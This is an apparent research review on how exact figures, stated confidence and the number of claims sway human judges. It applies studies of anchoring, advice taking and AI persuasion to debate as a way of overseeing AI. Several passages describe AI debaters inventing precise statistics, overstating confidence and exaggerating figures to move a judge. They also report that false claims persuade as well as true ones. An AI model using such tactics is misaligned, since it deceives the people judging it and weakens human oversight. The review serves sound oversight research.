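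In the first of five experiments, 223 German estate agents and 230 people from other professions saw a house listed at about €980,000, in a price with between two and eight exact digits. Half of the more exact prices were slightly above €980,000 and half slightly below, so that the effect of exactness could be separated from the effect of a higher or lower price. Participants stated the most they would pay. The amounts below come from the curves that Loschelder and colleagues fitted to the answers.

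| Exact digits | Example of list price | Amateurs would pay | Estate agents would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €980,000 | €602,000 | €641,000 |
| 5 | €981,210 | €691,000 | €724,000 |
| 8 | €981,218.37 | €779,000 | €616,000 |

Amateurs offered more with every added digit. For the agents, the effect peaked at about five digits and then reversed. A second experiment, in which jewellers and amateurs priced a diamond necklace, found the same two patterns. In a third, estate agents would pay more for a chemical plant listed at €25,750,000 than for one listed at €26,000,000 or €25,748,637, so the reversal does not depend on the price including cents.

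A difference of €177,000 between amateurs who saw nearly identical prices is large, but individual answers varied widely. Across the experiments, the correlation between exactness and amateurs' answers was 0.21, so exactness accounted for about 4% of the variation. Pooling the experiments shows a clear contrast between amateurs and experts, but in each of the first two experiments, the difference between the shapes of their curves narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

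In the last two experiments, some of the exact figures came with a reason. In one, 179 people in the car trade considered a used Peugeot offered for about €28,000. For some of those who saw the most exact price, the seller explained that it adjusted an expert's appraisal for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. In the other, 171 recruiters considered a candidate who asked for a salary of about €48,000. For some recruiters, the candidate explained that the figure was based on a salary survey and the candidate's qualifications. The table shows the most that participants would pay on average.

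| | Round | Moderately exact | Exact to the cent | Exact to the cent, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | €21,875 | €23,285 | €23,586 | €24,222 |
| Car salespeople | €22,447 | €23,931 | €20,929 | €23,350 |
| Recruiters | €41,700 | €43,393 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

The salespeople offered less when the price was stated to the cent, but most of this drop disappeared when the price came with an explanation. The pattern was less clear among the recruiters, and the benefit of an explanation could more easily be due to chance. Recruiters who saw the moderately exact salary, however, offered slightly less when the candidate explained it.

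The mechanics knew cars but seldom negotiated their sale, and they responded like amateurs. This suggests that familiarity with bargaining, rather than with cars, protected the salespeople. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision in Price Decisions* (Frech, Loschelder and Friese, 2019) tested this idea on 400 estate agents, who negotiated over either a house or a motor yacht. Overly precise prices backfired in both cases, so the agents did not need to know the market to distrust the price.

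Loschelder and colleagues also asked participants how competent the other side seemed. These ratings statistically accounted for the effects of exactness in all five experiments, whereas the exactness of participants' own counteroffers, a proxy for the size of their mental steps, did not. The comparison is slightly biased towards competence because one of the four statements in the competence rating was that the seller "proposed a fair price", and anyone who agrees with that will pay more. The number of digits in a counteroffer is also only a rough guide to how someone reached it.

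The reversal among experts is harder to explain by mental steps. Loschelder and colleagues accept that smaller steps might still matter when people estimate something without a negotiating partner. They also expect the reversal to disappear in stock trading, where very exact prices are normal.

### From naming a number to picking an answer

In the software debate, the judge has to decide whether the change removes at least a tenth of failures. An anchor can alter that verdict only by moving the judge's estimate across the 10% line. Suppose the judge's estimate moves 40% of the way towards the debater's "4.3%", the same share as the index at the doughnut stand. A judge who would otherwise have guessed 20% ends up at 13.7% and still says yes, while one who would have guessed 12% ends up at 8.9% and says no. Even a strong anchor therefore leaves many verdicts unchanged, and it matters most when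 the judge's own estimate would have been close to 10%.

The way people answer also seems to affect whether anchoring occurs. When Röseler and colleagues asked people to type in the lengths of rivers, estimates differed by an average of 1,567 km between rivers with high anchors and rivers with low ones. When people instead marked the distance between two cities on a line, the effect reversed, and raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km.

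Röseler and colleagues also ran what they believe is the first anchoring experiment in which people choose between two answers. Sixty participants saw a screen full of the letters b and d for two seconds, then chose between two possible counts of the b's. Before some of the screens, they received a hint such as "There are more than 15". On those screens, the wrong answer was closer to the hint than the right answer was. If there were 40 b's, the wrong answer might be 30.

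The hint had no statistically significant effect, alone or in combination with time pressure. But the experiment had planned for 100 participants, and its estimates don't rule out an effect. By those estimates, a typical participant without time pressure chose correctly 59% of the time with no hint and 57% with one. Under time pressure, the figures were 64% and 55%. A drop of nine points would matter in a debate, so the result is weak evidence that judges who choose between answers are unaffected by anchors.

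Some debate protocols ask judges for the probability that an answer is right. A debater's claim to be "95% sure" is a more plausible anchor for that probability than a claim that failures fell by 4.3%, because anchors are weaker when they measure a different kind of quantity from the one being estimated.

Judges can also reject a figure outright. *Information Uptake* (Schweickart, 2015) places anchors and advice on one scale of credibility and argues that people mostly decide deliberately whether to use a number. In experiments where people estimated the populations of countries, they were more likely to reject the number they received when they could see their own earlier estimate. Studies of advice measure such decisions by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

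If an exact number works by making people adjust in smaller steps, it should have little effect on a debate judge who never estimates anything. If it works by making the speaker seem competent, it could help the debater on every point, even those that involve no numbers. Negotiation experiments favour the second explanation, but they measured prices and impressions of the seller, not which of two opposing speakers people believed.

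In Zhang and Schwarz's experiment, exact prices lost their advantage over round ones when a computer program supplied them, but that program only reported an average. An AI debater is also a machine, but it writes for a particular judge and appears to choose its figures for a purpose, so people may respond to its exact figures much as they would to a person's.

Experienced judges may be less suspicious of exact figures than the estate agents were. In software testing, a figure such as 4.3% is ordinary, like an exact price on the stock market, and would not make the debater look incompetent. If a figure seems too exact, the debater can explain where it came from. The car salespeople could not check the seller's reasons for the price, but they offered about €2,400 more after reading them.

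## Do people follow advisors who sound exact and certain?

People tend to prefer advisors who give exact figures and sound certain, and they often give their advice more weight. But exact figures can lose this advantage when listeners doubt the source, and confident advisors can lose influence once listeners discover their mistakes. A debate judge often cannot tell which source to doubt and may never learn who was right.

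### How far advice moves people

Most experiments on advice use a *judge-advisor system*, in which a person estimates a quantity, hears an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer. These three numbers give the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 200, hears 300 and settles on 240 has a weight of advice of

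(240 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.4

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. The average across published experiments is about 0.39. The best weight is 0.5 when the advisor is as accurate as the listener and their errors are independent, so people usually give such advisors too little weight.

An average can hide very different reactions to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments and sorted people by whether they declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, and few people adopted the advice outright, but in some experiments more people declined it than compromised.

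This difference matters when the judge has to give a verdict. In the software debate, judges who first guess 20% all keep their verdict if each moves 40% of the way to the debater's 4.3%. If 40% of them instead adopt the debater's figure and the rest ignore it, the average weight given to that figure is the same, but 40% of the verdicts change.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use a model of advice that suggests how an exact figure could gain weight. They assume that people weight each number by how reliable they think it is. Let r be the variance of the error that listeners expect in their own estimate, divided by the variance they expect in the advisor's. Then

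weight of advice = r / (1 + r)

A weight of 0.4 corresponds to an r of 2/3, meaning the listener expects the advisor's errors to have 1.5 times the variance of their own. If the listener hears an exact figure and concludes that the advisor is as reliable as they are, r rises to 1, the weight rises to 0.5, and the final estimate in the first example becomes 250 instead of 240. The weight depends only on how reliable the advisor seems, so the listener moves just as far if the exact figure is invented.

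### Do exact figures make advice more persuasive?

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people take exactness as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes one of their experiments, in which volunteers read other people's answers to geography questions. Some answers were in whole miles, such as 21, and others were in hundredths of a mile, such as 20.85. The volunteers thought the people who gave more digits were more confident.

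In a second experiment, volunteers played a game similar to the television show *The Price Is Right*. They saw audience members' price suggestions, some round, like $60, and some more exact, like $63. They then chose which audience members should advise them in later rounds, and preferred those who had given more exact prices. Like a debate judge, they were choosing between speakers, but they were deciding whose advice to hear next, which is easier to reverse than a verdict on whose claim is true.

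Schultze and Loschelder (2021), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested how far people follow exact advice once they have it. Each step in precision might make advice more persuasive, as it did with prices for amateurs, or too much precision might backfire, as it did with prices for estate agents. In an experiment with 195 people, advice taking tended to rise with precision, though not strongly, and they found no reversal. People who thought the advice was better followed it more, and this impression statistically accounted for the effect of precision. The experiment did not vary the impression separately, so it cannot establish that the impression caused people to follow the advice.

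The unit of a figure can also make it seem more exact. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) told 90 students how long a construction project should take and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The students marked dates 140 days apart when the estimate was "1 year", 105 days apart when it was "12 months", and 84 days apart when it was "52 weeks". The three estimates describe almost the same length of time, so the students must have inferred the extra certainty from the wording.

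The choice of unit also affected a decision between two products. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to imagine renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike in difficult terrain. They could choose a cheaper device whose battery lasted up to two hours or a more expensive one that lasted up to three. When the descriptions gave all times in minutes, 57% chose the cheaper device, compared with 26% when the times were in hours. With about 42 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 51 percentage points. Still, the result is useful because participants had to pick an option, as a debate judge does, and nobody had drawn their attention to the units.

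Exact figures can also make advice from AI more persuasive. *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five studies of how consumers respond to information from AI. People evaluated the information more favourably, and were more willing to act on it, when it contained exact numbers. In three of the studies, trust in the AI statistically accounted for the effect. The effect also varied with what else people knew. It depended on how accurate the AI's information was in one study, and on the quality of the recommended products in another.

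Their results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that exact prices had no extra influence when a computer program calculated them. People may see a purpose in an AI's recommendations that they don't see in a calculated average, or their expectations of computers may have changed in the eight years between the two papers. The tasks differed in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

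The setting may affect how much listeners value precision. Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, compared precise and supportive styles of advice and concluded that people in risky situations care more about competence than about emotional reassurance. A precise style can include much more than numbers, so the study is only indirect evidence about the effect of precise figures.

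An experiment's results can also depend on what it compares an exact figure with. Beltrama, Solt and Burnett, in *Context, precision, and social perception*, asked people to evaluate speakers who said "forty-nine minutes", "about fifty minutes" or just "fifty minutes". Whether the wording was exact or openly approximate affected impressions of the speaker's status and solidarity with others. A debate experiment that compared "4.3%" only with "about 4%" would therefore test the effect of the word "about" along with that of the missing decimal.

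### What happens when listeners distrust the source?

Zhang and Schwarz tested whether precision still matters when the speaker probably doesn't know the answer. They gave 128 people a news article saying that a new type of car would be released in either "2 years" or "104 weeks". Half read that the date came from the manufacturer's chief research officer, who was known for planning projects well. The others read that it was a rumour from a car fans' website. Participants estimated how long any delay would last.

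| Source of the date | Expected delay after "2 years" | Expected delay after "104 weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| Chief research officer | 17.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Rumour on a fan website | 17.4 months | 13.8 months |

People expected eight months less delay when the research officer gave the date in the finer unit. The reduction was smaller when the date came from a rumour, and could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two sources narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance for expected delay, but met it for people's ratings of how likely the car was to arrive on time.

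The effect of a precise unit can also depend on whether people think the speaker is honest. Zhang and Schwarz asked 65 people to imagine that a power company had promised to restore electricity within "4 days" or "96 hours". When the company had a reputation for being trustworthy, people put the chance that power would return on the fourth day at 26% if the promise was in days and 49% if it was in hours. When the company had repeatedly falsified its financial reports, the unit made no reliable difference.

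These experiments told participants which source to doubt. A debate judge knows that at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong, but not which one. A judge who is suspicious of both debaters might ignore all exact figures, including those an honest debater took from the log. Suspicion may also come too late. Zhang and Schwarz point out that people usually have to work out what a speaker wants them to conclude before they can correct for an attempt to mislead them.

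### Confidence as a cue

The *confidence heuristic* is the tendency to take a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) found support for it in experiments with different kinds of material and ways of communicating. The member of a pair with stronger evidence typically suggested an answer first, so speaking first may also persuade people.

The heuristic is reasonable when speakers want the listener to reach the right answer and their confidence reflects the strength of their evidence. Both conditions can fail in a debate. A debater on the wrong side wants the judge to reach the wrong answer, and can write "I am 95% sure" however weak the evidence is.

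Research on human groups suggests that sounding certain could persuade people. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) reviews earlier studies, which found that jurors give more weight to confident eyewitnesses and that confident people have more influence in groups. People also use confidence to settle disagreements, even when it does not match accuracy.

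But some listeners distrust confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score low on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind, take high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who score high tend to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggests that certainty is possible. They might distrust an advisor who claims to be 95% sure who will win a close election, but not one who claims to be 95% sure of the result of a calculation.

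Listeners in that research also paid attention to how much a forecaster's confidence varied between predictions. Someone who is 90% sure of one prediction and 60% sure of another seems to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. An advisor can therefore seem more expert if their confidence is lower on average but varies more. A debater could also imitate this, for instance by admitting doubt on minor points to sound certain about the decisive one.

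### What competition does to advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) suggest that some advisors deliberately overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit from sounding certain or to be penalized for admitting doubt. Gaertig and Simmons cite some support for this expectation, including work by Price and Stone (2004) and by Radzevick and Moore (2011).

Competition can strengthen the incentive to overstate confidence. If two advisors are each right 70% of the time and a client hires whichever one claims to be surer, claiming 71% beats claiming 70%, and claiming 72% beats both. If nobody checks their claims, the advisors will keep raising them until both claim to be certain.

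A scoring rule would discourage this exaggeration, but only if the penalty is large enough. Under the Brier score, an advisor who is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.27 for saying 95%. The advisor will still exaggerate if the benefit of winning the client outweighs the extra 0.06. A debater rewarded only for winning faces no such penalty.

An advisor may also exaggerate the figure itself. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an advisor wants the listener's final estimate to reach a target, which may or may not be the truth. Suppose the target is 300, the listener starts at 200, and advice has a weight of 0.4. Saying 300 would bring the listener only to 240, so the advisor says 450:

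200 + 0.4 × (450 − 200) = 300

Now suppose that the listener also consults a personal AI, trusts it as much as the advisor, and hears 200 from it. The listener gives 3/7 of the weight to their own estimate and 2/7 to each source. The advisor must therefore go up to 550:

(3/7 × 200) + (2/7 × 550) + (2/7 × 200) = 300

The advisor exaggerates here even when 300 is the right answer, because an honest figure would not move the listener far enough. But the model assumes that the listener does not notice the exaggeration and gives an extreme figure as much weight as a moderate one. Pescetelli and Yeung note that people tend to give less weight to advice far from their own opinion, so a figure of 550 might move a real listener less than the formula predicts.

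Liu and Sinchaisri also had 69 people play a forecasting game about running a city. When players received recommendations from two AI systems, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate and divided the rest between the two. Adjusting one system's advice to offset the other's error made the final forecasts more accurate on average, although some error remained. In a debate, both sides can exaggerate, so a judge who averages their figures could arrive at almost any answer.

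### How people react to admitted uncertainty

An advisor can admit that a figure is uncertain by giving a range or by saying so in words, and people react differently to the two. A LessWrong post, *Paper summary*, describes five surveys in which people saw a number alone, with a range, or with a statement that it was uncertain. Expressing uncertainty made people more likely to see the number as uncertain, and the statement had a larger effect than the range. In the fifth survey, where the effects were smaller, neither the range nor the statement reliably changed how much people trusted the number. People's political views affected their trust in the numbers but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

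This suggests that admitting uncertainty does not always hurt the speaker. It is consistent with the finding that people prefer a narrow range that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. People in those experiments compared two ranges and could reward the more informative one, whereas people in the surveys saw only one version of the number. A debate judge sees both sides, so a debater who honestly gives a wide range may be at a disadvantage against an opponent who gives an exact figure, and the surveys would not detect this.

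### When mistakes come to light

Confidence makes people trust a speaker less when they learn that the speaker was wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung cite work by Tenney and colleagues (2007) in which people distrusted witnesses who were confident but unreliable. They add, citing Sah and colleagues (2013), that this happens at least when people receive feedback or can easily get it.

Probability theory gives a reason to react this way. Suppose an advisor claims to be right 95% of the time, and a listener thinks it equally likely that the claim is true or that the advisor is right only 70% of the time. If the advisor then makes a mistake, the odds that the true rate is 70% become

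0.30 / 0.05 = 6 to 1

The listener should now be 86% sure that the advisor was exaggerating. A correct answer is much weaker evidence in the other direction, since it multiplies the odds of exaggeration by only 0.74 (0.70 / 0.95). The advisor would need six correct answers in a row to make up for the mistake. An advisor who had claimed 70% would lose much less credibility, because listeners would expect three mistakes in every ten answers.

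Someone who states an exact figure could lose credibility if the figure turns out to be wrong. In InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, Oppenheimer, one of the researchers behind the *Price Is Right* experiment, compared this to the way people become more sceptical of someone who was confident and wrong. He added that researchers had not tested the idea on investment advice.

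Researchers disagree about how much the size of an AI system's mistake affects people's trust in it. According to Freel and colleagues (2025), some studies suggest that any noticeable mistake reduces trust by a similar amount, while others find that the effect depends on how easily people can detect the mistake and how they interpret it. If detectability matters, an invented percentage may be one of the safer mistakes for a debater, because a judge who cannot see the log cannot easily notice it.

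### Do people notice when an AI advisor is repeatedly wrong?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. The researchers had told the advisor which answer to defend. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, the wrong answer every time or, in some experiments, each half the time. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

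The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the advisor. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with it, while others saw only a one-line hint. Half of the groups learned the right answer after each question. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer at the end.

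| | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to resist an advisor that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed it ten points more often than an advisor that had always been right, though this difference could be due to chance. But feedback also made an advisor with a good record more persuasive when it was wrong. The students most likely to give up a correct answer were those who had seen the advisor be right four times and then argued with it about the fifth question.

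An advisor with a bad record could still persuade participants who were unsure of their answer to the last question. In the first experiment, where participants received feedback, 61% accepted the answer of an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row, compared with 95% for one that had been right. In the second experiment, where they received no feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%.

Participants noticed some of the bad arguments. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the advisor won 81% of its disagreements with students when it defended the right answer and 48% when it defended the wrong one. But participants don't seem to have used what they noticed to judge the advisor on the last question. In the second experiment, people rated the always-wrong advisor as making incorrect statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point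 scale), yet they followed both equally often.

People also had trouble telling why an advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, they thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them were almost equally likely explanations. A judge who mistakes deception for honest error might wrongly expect the advisor to do better on an easier question.

A good record helped an AI advisor more than a human one. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants on the last question if it had been right four times, and 55% if it had been right twice. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

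People generally began with high trust in the AI advisors, and feedback mostly reduced that trust when the advisor was wrong. Lee also concludes, in *The confidence equation*, that trust in AI develops through repeated experience with feedback, and recommends training that shows staff an AI failing as well as succeeding. Jones and colleagues varied the advisor's record but not how exact or confident it sounded, so their results do not show whether exact figures make a bad advisor harder to recognise.

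### Can people judge an advisor without feedback?

Pescetelli and Yeung found that people can recognize good advisors even without feedback, at least on a simple task. They briefly showed 46 volunteers two boxes of dots and asked which contained more. A recorded voice then gave an advisor's opinion, either tentatively ("I think") or confidently ("I'm sure"), and the volunteers could revise their answers. The four advisors differed in how often they were right and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Half of the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback. Both groups valued the accurate advisors and those whose confidence matched their accuracy.

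Without feedback, people can use their own answers as a rough check on an advisor. If a person is right with probability a, the advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a question with two answers with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a person answers 70% of questions correctly, they will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. The advisors differ by 20 points in accuracy but only 8 points in agreement, though the person could still notice the difference over many questions. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people improve this check by giving more weight to agreement on questions where they are confident. If the same person is right 90% of the time when confident, they will agree with the two advisors on 74% and 58% of those questions, a gap of 16 points.

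The check fails for someone who is right only half the time. When a is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever b is, so good and bad advisors agree with that person equally often. Jones and colleagues deliberately created this situation. On the first four questions, participants had confidently given two right answers and two wrong ones, and every advisor agreed with them twice. This helps explain why their participants learned so little without feedback, while those who counted dots learned quite a lot. In everyday life, people are usually right more than half the time about things they feel sure of, so they may be better at recognising bad advisors than the students were.

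People can also judge numerical advice by whether the number is plausible. Jones and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people guessed the dates of historical events and received an advisor's best guess and a range. Someone who knew roughly when the US constitution was signed would recognize that an advisor who answered 1450 was ignorant, but would find 1778 credible, although the right year is 1787. In the software debate, a judge who knows that most changes of this kind cut failures by a few percent might dismiss a claim of 90%, but would have no reason to prefer 4.3% to 3.4%.

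Agreement can also mislead people. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that someone who relies on it will overestimate advisors who share their biases. If a judge and a debater both believe a popular but false statistic, the judge will think the debater more reliable each time the debater repeats it.

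## How much of AI's persuasive power comes from figures?

AI systems can change people's opinions in a few minutes of conversation, and they are usually most persuasive when they give many facts. Those facts often include figures, but few experiments come close to measuring what the figures add. In one small experiment, some AI debaters argued from statistics while others could use any kind of argument. Several much larger experiments counted all factual claims, with or without numbers.

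### Debates built on invented statistics

In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people complete six interactions each, 198 in total. At the start and end of each interaction, participants rated a statement, such as that internet access should count as a basic human right, from 1 to 7. In four of the six, they defended their view over three rounds against GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap language model that took the other side. In the other two, they read a short argument, one written by a person and the other by the model.

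The debates differed in how the model argued. In the plain version, it just tried to change the participant's mind. In the statistics version, it relied on realistic-looking statistics with sources, and could invent them if it had no real ones. In the personalised version, it tailored its case to the participant's age, gender, job, education, country and personality. In the mixed version, three copies of the model planned each reply together. One worked from the participant's profile, one supplied statistics and one wrote the reply. In a debate about social media, the statistics copy cited a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute", in which 62% of users believed that moderation leads to healthier discussion. The reply shown to the participant included the 62% figure but attributed it only to "a study".

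| | Participants who moved towards the other side | Average shift on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 42.7% ± 17.1 | 0.78 ± 0.46 |
| Debate with statistics | 43.5% ± 16.9 | 0.82 ± 0.45 |
| Personalised debate | 34.0% ± 16.9 | 0.48 ± 0.47 |
| Mixed debate | 51.0% ± 17.0 | 1.15 ± 0.45 |
| Argument written by a person | 32.1% ± 16.3 | 0.83 ± 0.46 |
| Argument written by the model | 45.9% ± 17.1 | 0.72 ± 0.46 |

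The statistics version did 0.8 percentage points better than the plain one. With 33 people, each participant accounts for about 3 points, so the difference is about a quarter of one participant's share. If the two versions had been tested on separate groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 24 points, and statistics could have made the model anything from 23 points less persuasive to 25 points more. The actual margin may be somewhat narrower because the same people took part in both. An experiment with separate groups would need roughly 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 10 points.

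A second problem, which more participants would not have solved, is that the plain version also contained statistics. Language models tend to rely on facts when asked to persuade, and Timm and colleagues describe both versions as doing so. The statistics version differed mainly in concentrating its argument on one or two false figures. No version used only true statistics, and the study did not vary how exact the figures were.

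Timm and colleagues read the mixed version's result as a sign that well-targeted statistics persuade people. They point out that the statistics version sometimes used figures its opponent was unlikely to care about, such as what climate reporting costs companies when the opponent wanted companies regulated. But the mixed version also added two more copies of the model and a shared plan, either of which could have improved its arguments. Its 8-point lead over the plain version is also well within the margin of error. The participants' situation was also unlike a debate judge's, since they had to keep arguing for their own side, which may have strengthened their original opinion.

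### More claims, more persuasion

There is far better evidence on the *quantity* of claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence.

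Presenting facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was given no particular strategy. Appealing to moral values did worse than using no strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, although with only eight strategies the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99.

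*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who argue competitively or for a living. The 56 elite competitive debaters among them, including four world champions, researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses for persuading people. The AI models were still more persuasive. For a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to the debaters' typical message length and writing speed.

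| | Words per message | Delay before a message | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | about 3 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | about 4.5 | −4.1 points |

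The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported effect of coaching, which added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% rise. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way. People also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it. Both ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as the ratings for how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt the AI understood them.

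Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. On a logarithmic scale, each additional claim matters less than the one before, so going from 4 claims to 12 has about the same effect as going from 12 to 37. This fits the experiment better than a fixed gain per claim. If each claim added 0.3 points, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the restricted AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2.

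### What a count of claims leaves out

These counts include every checkable claim, such as when a law passed, which country tried a policy, or how many people it affected. The main analyses in the two papers do not separate numerical claims from the rest, so they do not show whether figures persuade more than other facts. They also do not distinguish precise figures from rounded ones, so "The change cut failures by 4.3%" and "The change cut failures by about 4%" each count as one claim.

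A correlation between group averages can also arise without claims causing persuasion. Telling a model to present facts changes its tone, structure and choice of arguments as well as the number of claims. Restricting the AI changed the length of its messages and the time people waited for them. If long, fast messages persuade because readers have less chance to think of objections, persuasion would rise with the number of claims even if the claims had no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tested part of this by including word count and claim count in the same statistical model, and claim count had the stronger association with persuasion. The 89% applies to averages over hundreds of conversations, which remove most of the variation between people, so one person's reaction could still be very hard to predict.

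The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, which is a reason to doubt that the number of claims explains everything. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters 4 or 5. If only the number of claims mattered, and its effect followed the same logarithmic pattern as between the two versions of the AI, the debaters would have done nearly 4 points worse. They did equally well in fewer exchanges, so either each of their claims was more persuasive or they persuaded people in some other way.

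Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Which explanation is right matters for oversight, because a judge who weighs each claim could be right to be swayed more by a longer list, while one who treats quantity as a sign of strength would be easy to mislead with 37 weak claims.

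The results count against the alternative explanation that AI is more persuasive because it sounds certain. The AI models used fewer words that express conviction than the human persuaders, though they also hedged less, and adjusting for both differences did not reduce the AI's persuasive advantage.

### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in their experiments. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, and it judged 81% of the claims more accurate than not. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when presenting facts, of which 62% were accurate, and fewer than 10 when using other strategies, of which 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5's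 share of accurate claims also fell when it presented facts, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average combination made 5.6, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A listener heard between six and seven false claims instead of about one, but also about 15 true ones instead of five.

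The evidence suggests that false claims are a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what makes these models persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, while persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the instruction barely changed how much the model got wrong. But across all conditions, among models that made the same number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive.

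In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An invented figure may therefore persuade about as well as a real one, and a debater can invent as many as it needs.

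### A chatbot that promotes the better or the worse fund

Political opinions have no answer key, so these experiments cannot show how often persuasion leads people to a wrong verdict. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a right answer. Investors first decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. Someone who invests x each time ends up with an amount proportional to

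(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

An investment of 45 gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with B, so A is better. An investment of 100 gives 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B, so B is better. Market performance doesn't affect which provider is better, because both providers' results rise and fall together. The investors knew all four fees and could have worked out the answer with two multiplications.

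The experiment closely resembles a consultancy. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted one provider, chosen at random, and the investor made the decision. Without advice, 63.7% of investors picked the better provider. That share rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better provider (an increase of 23.6 points before rounding) and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one (a drop of 29.3 points).

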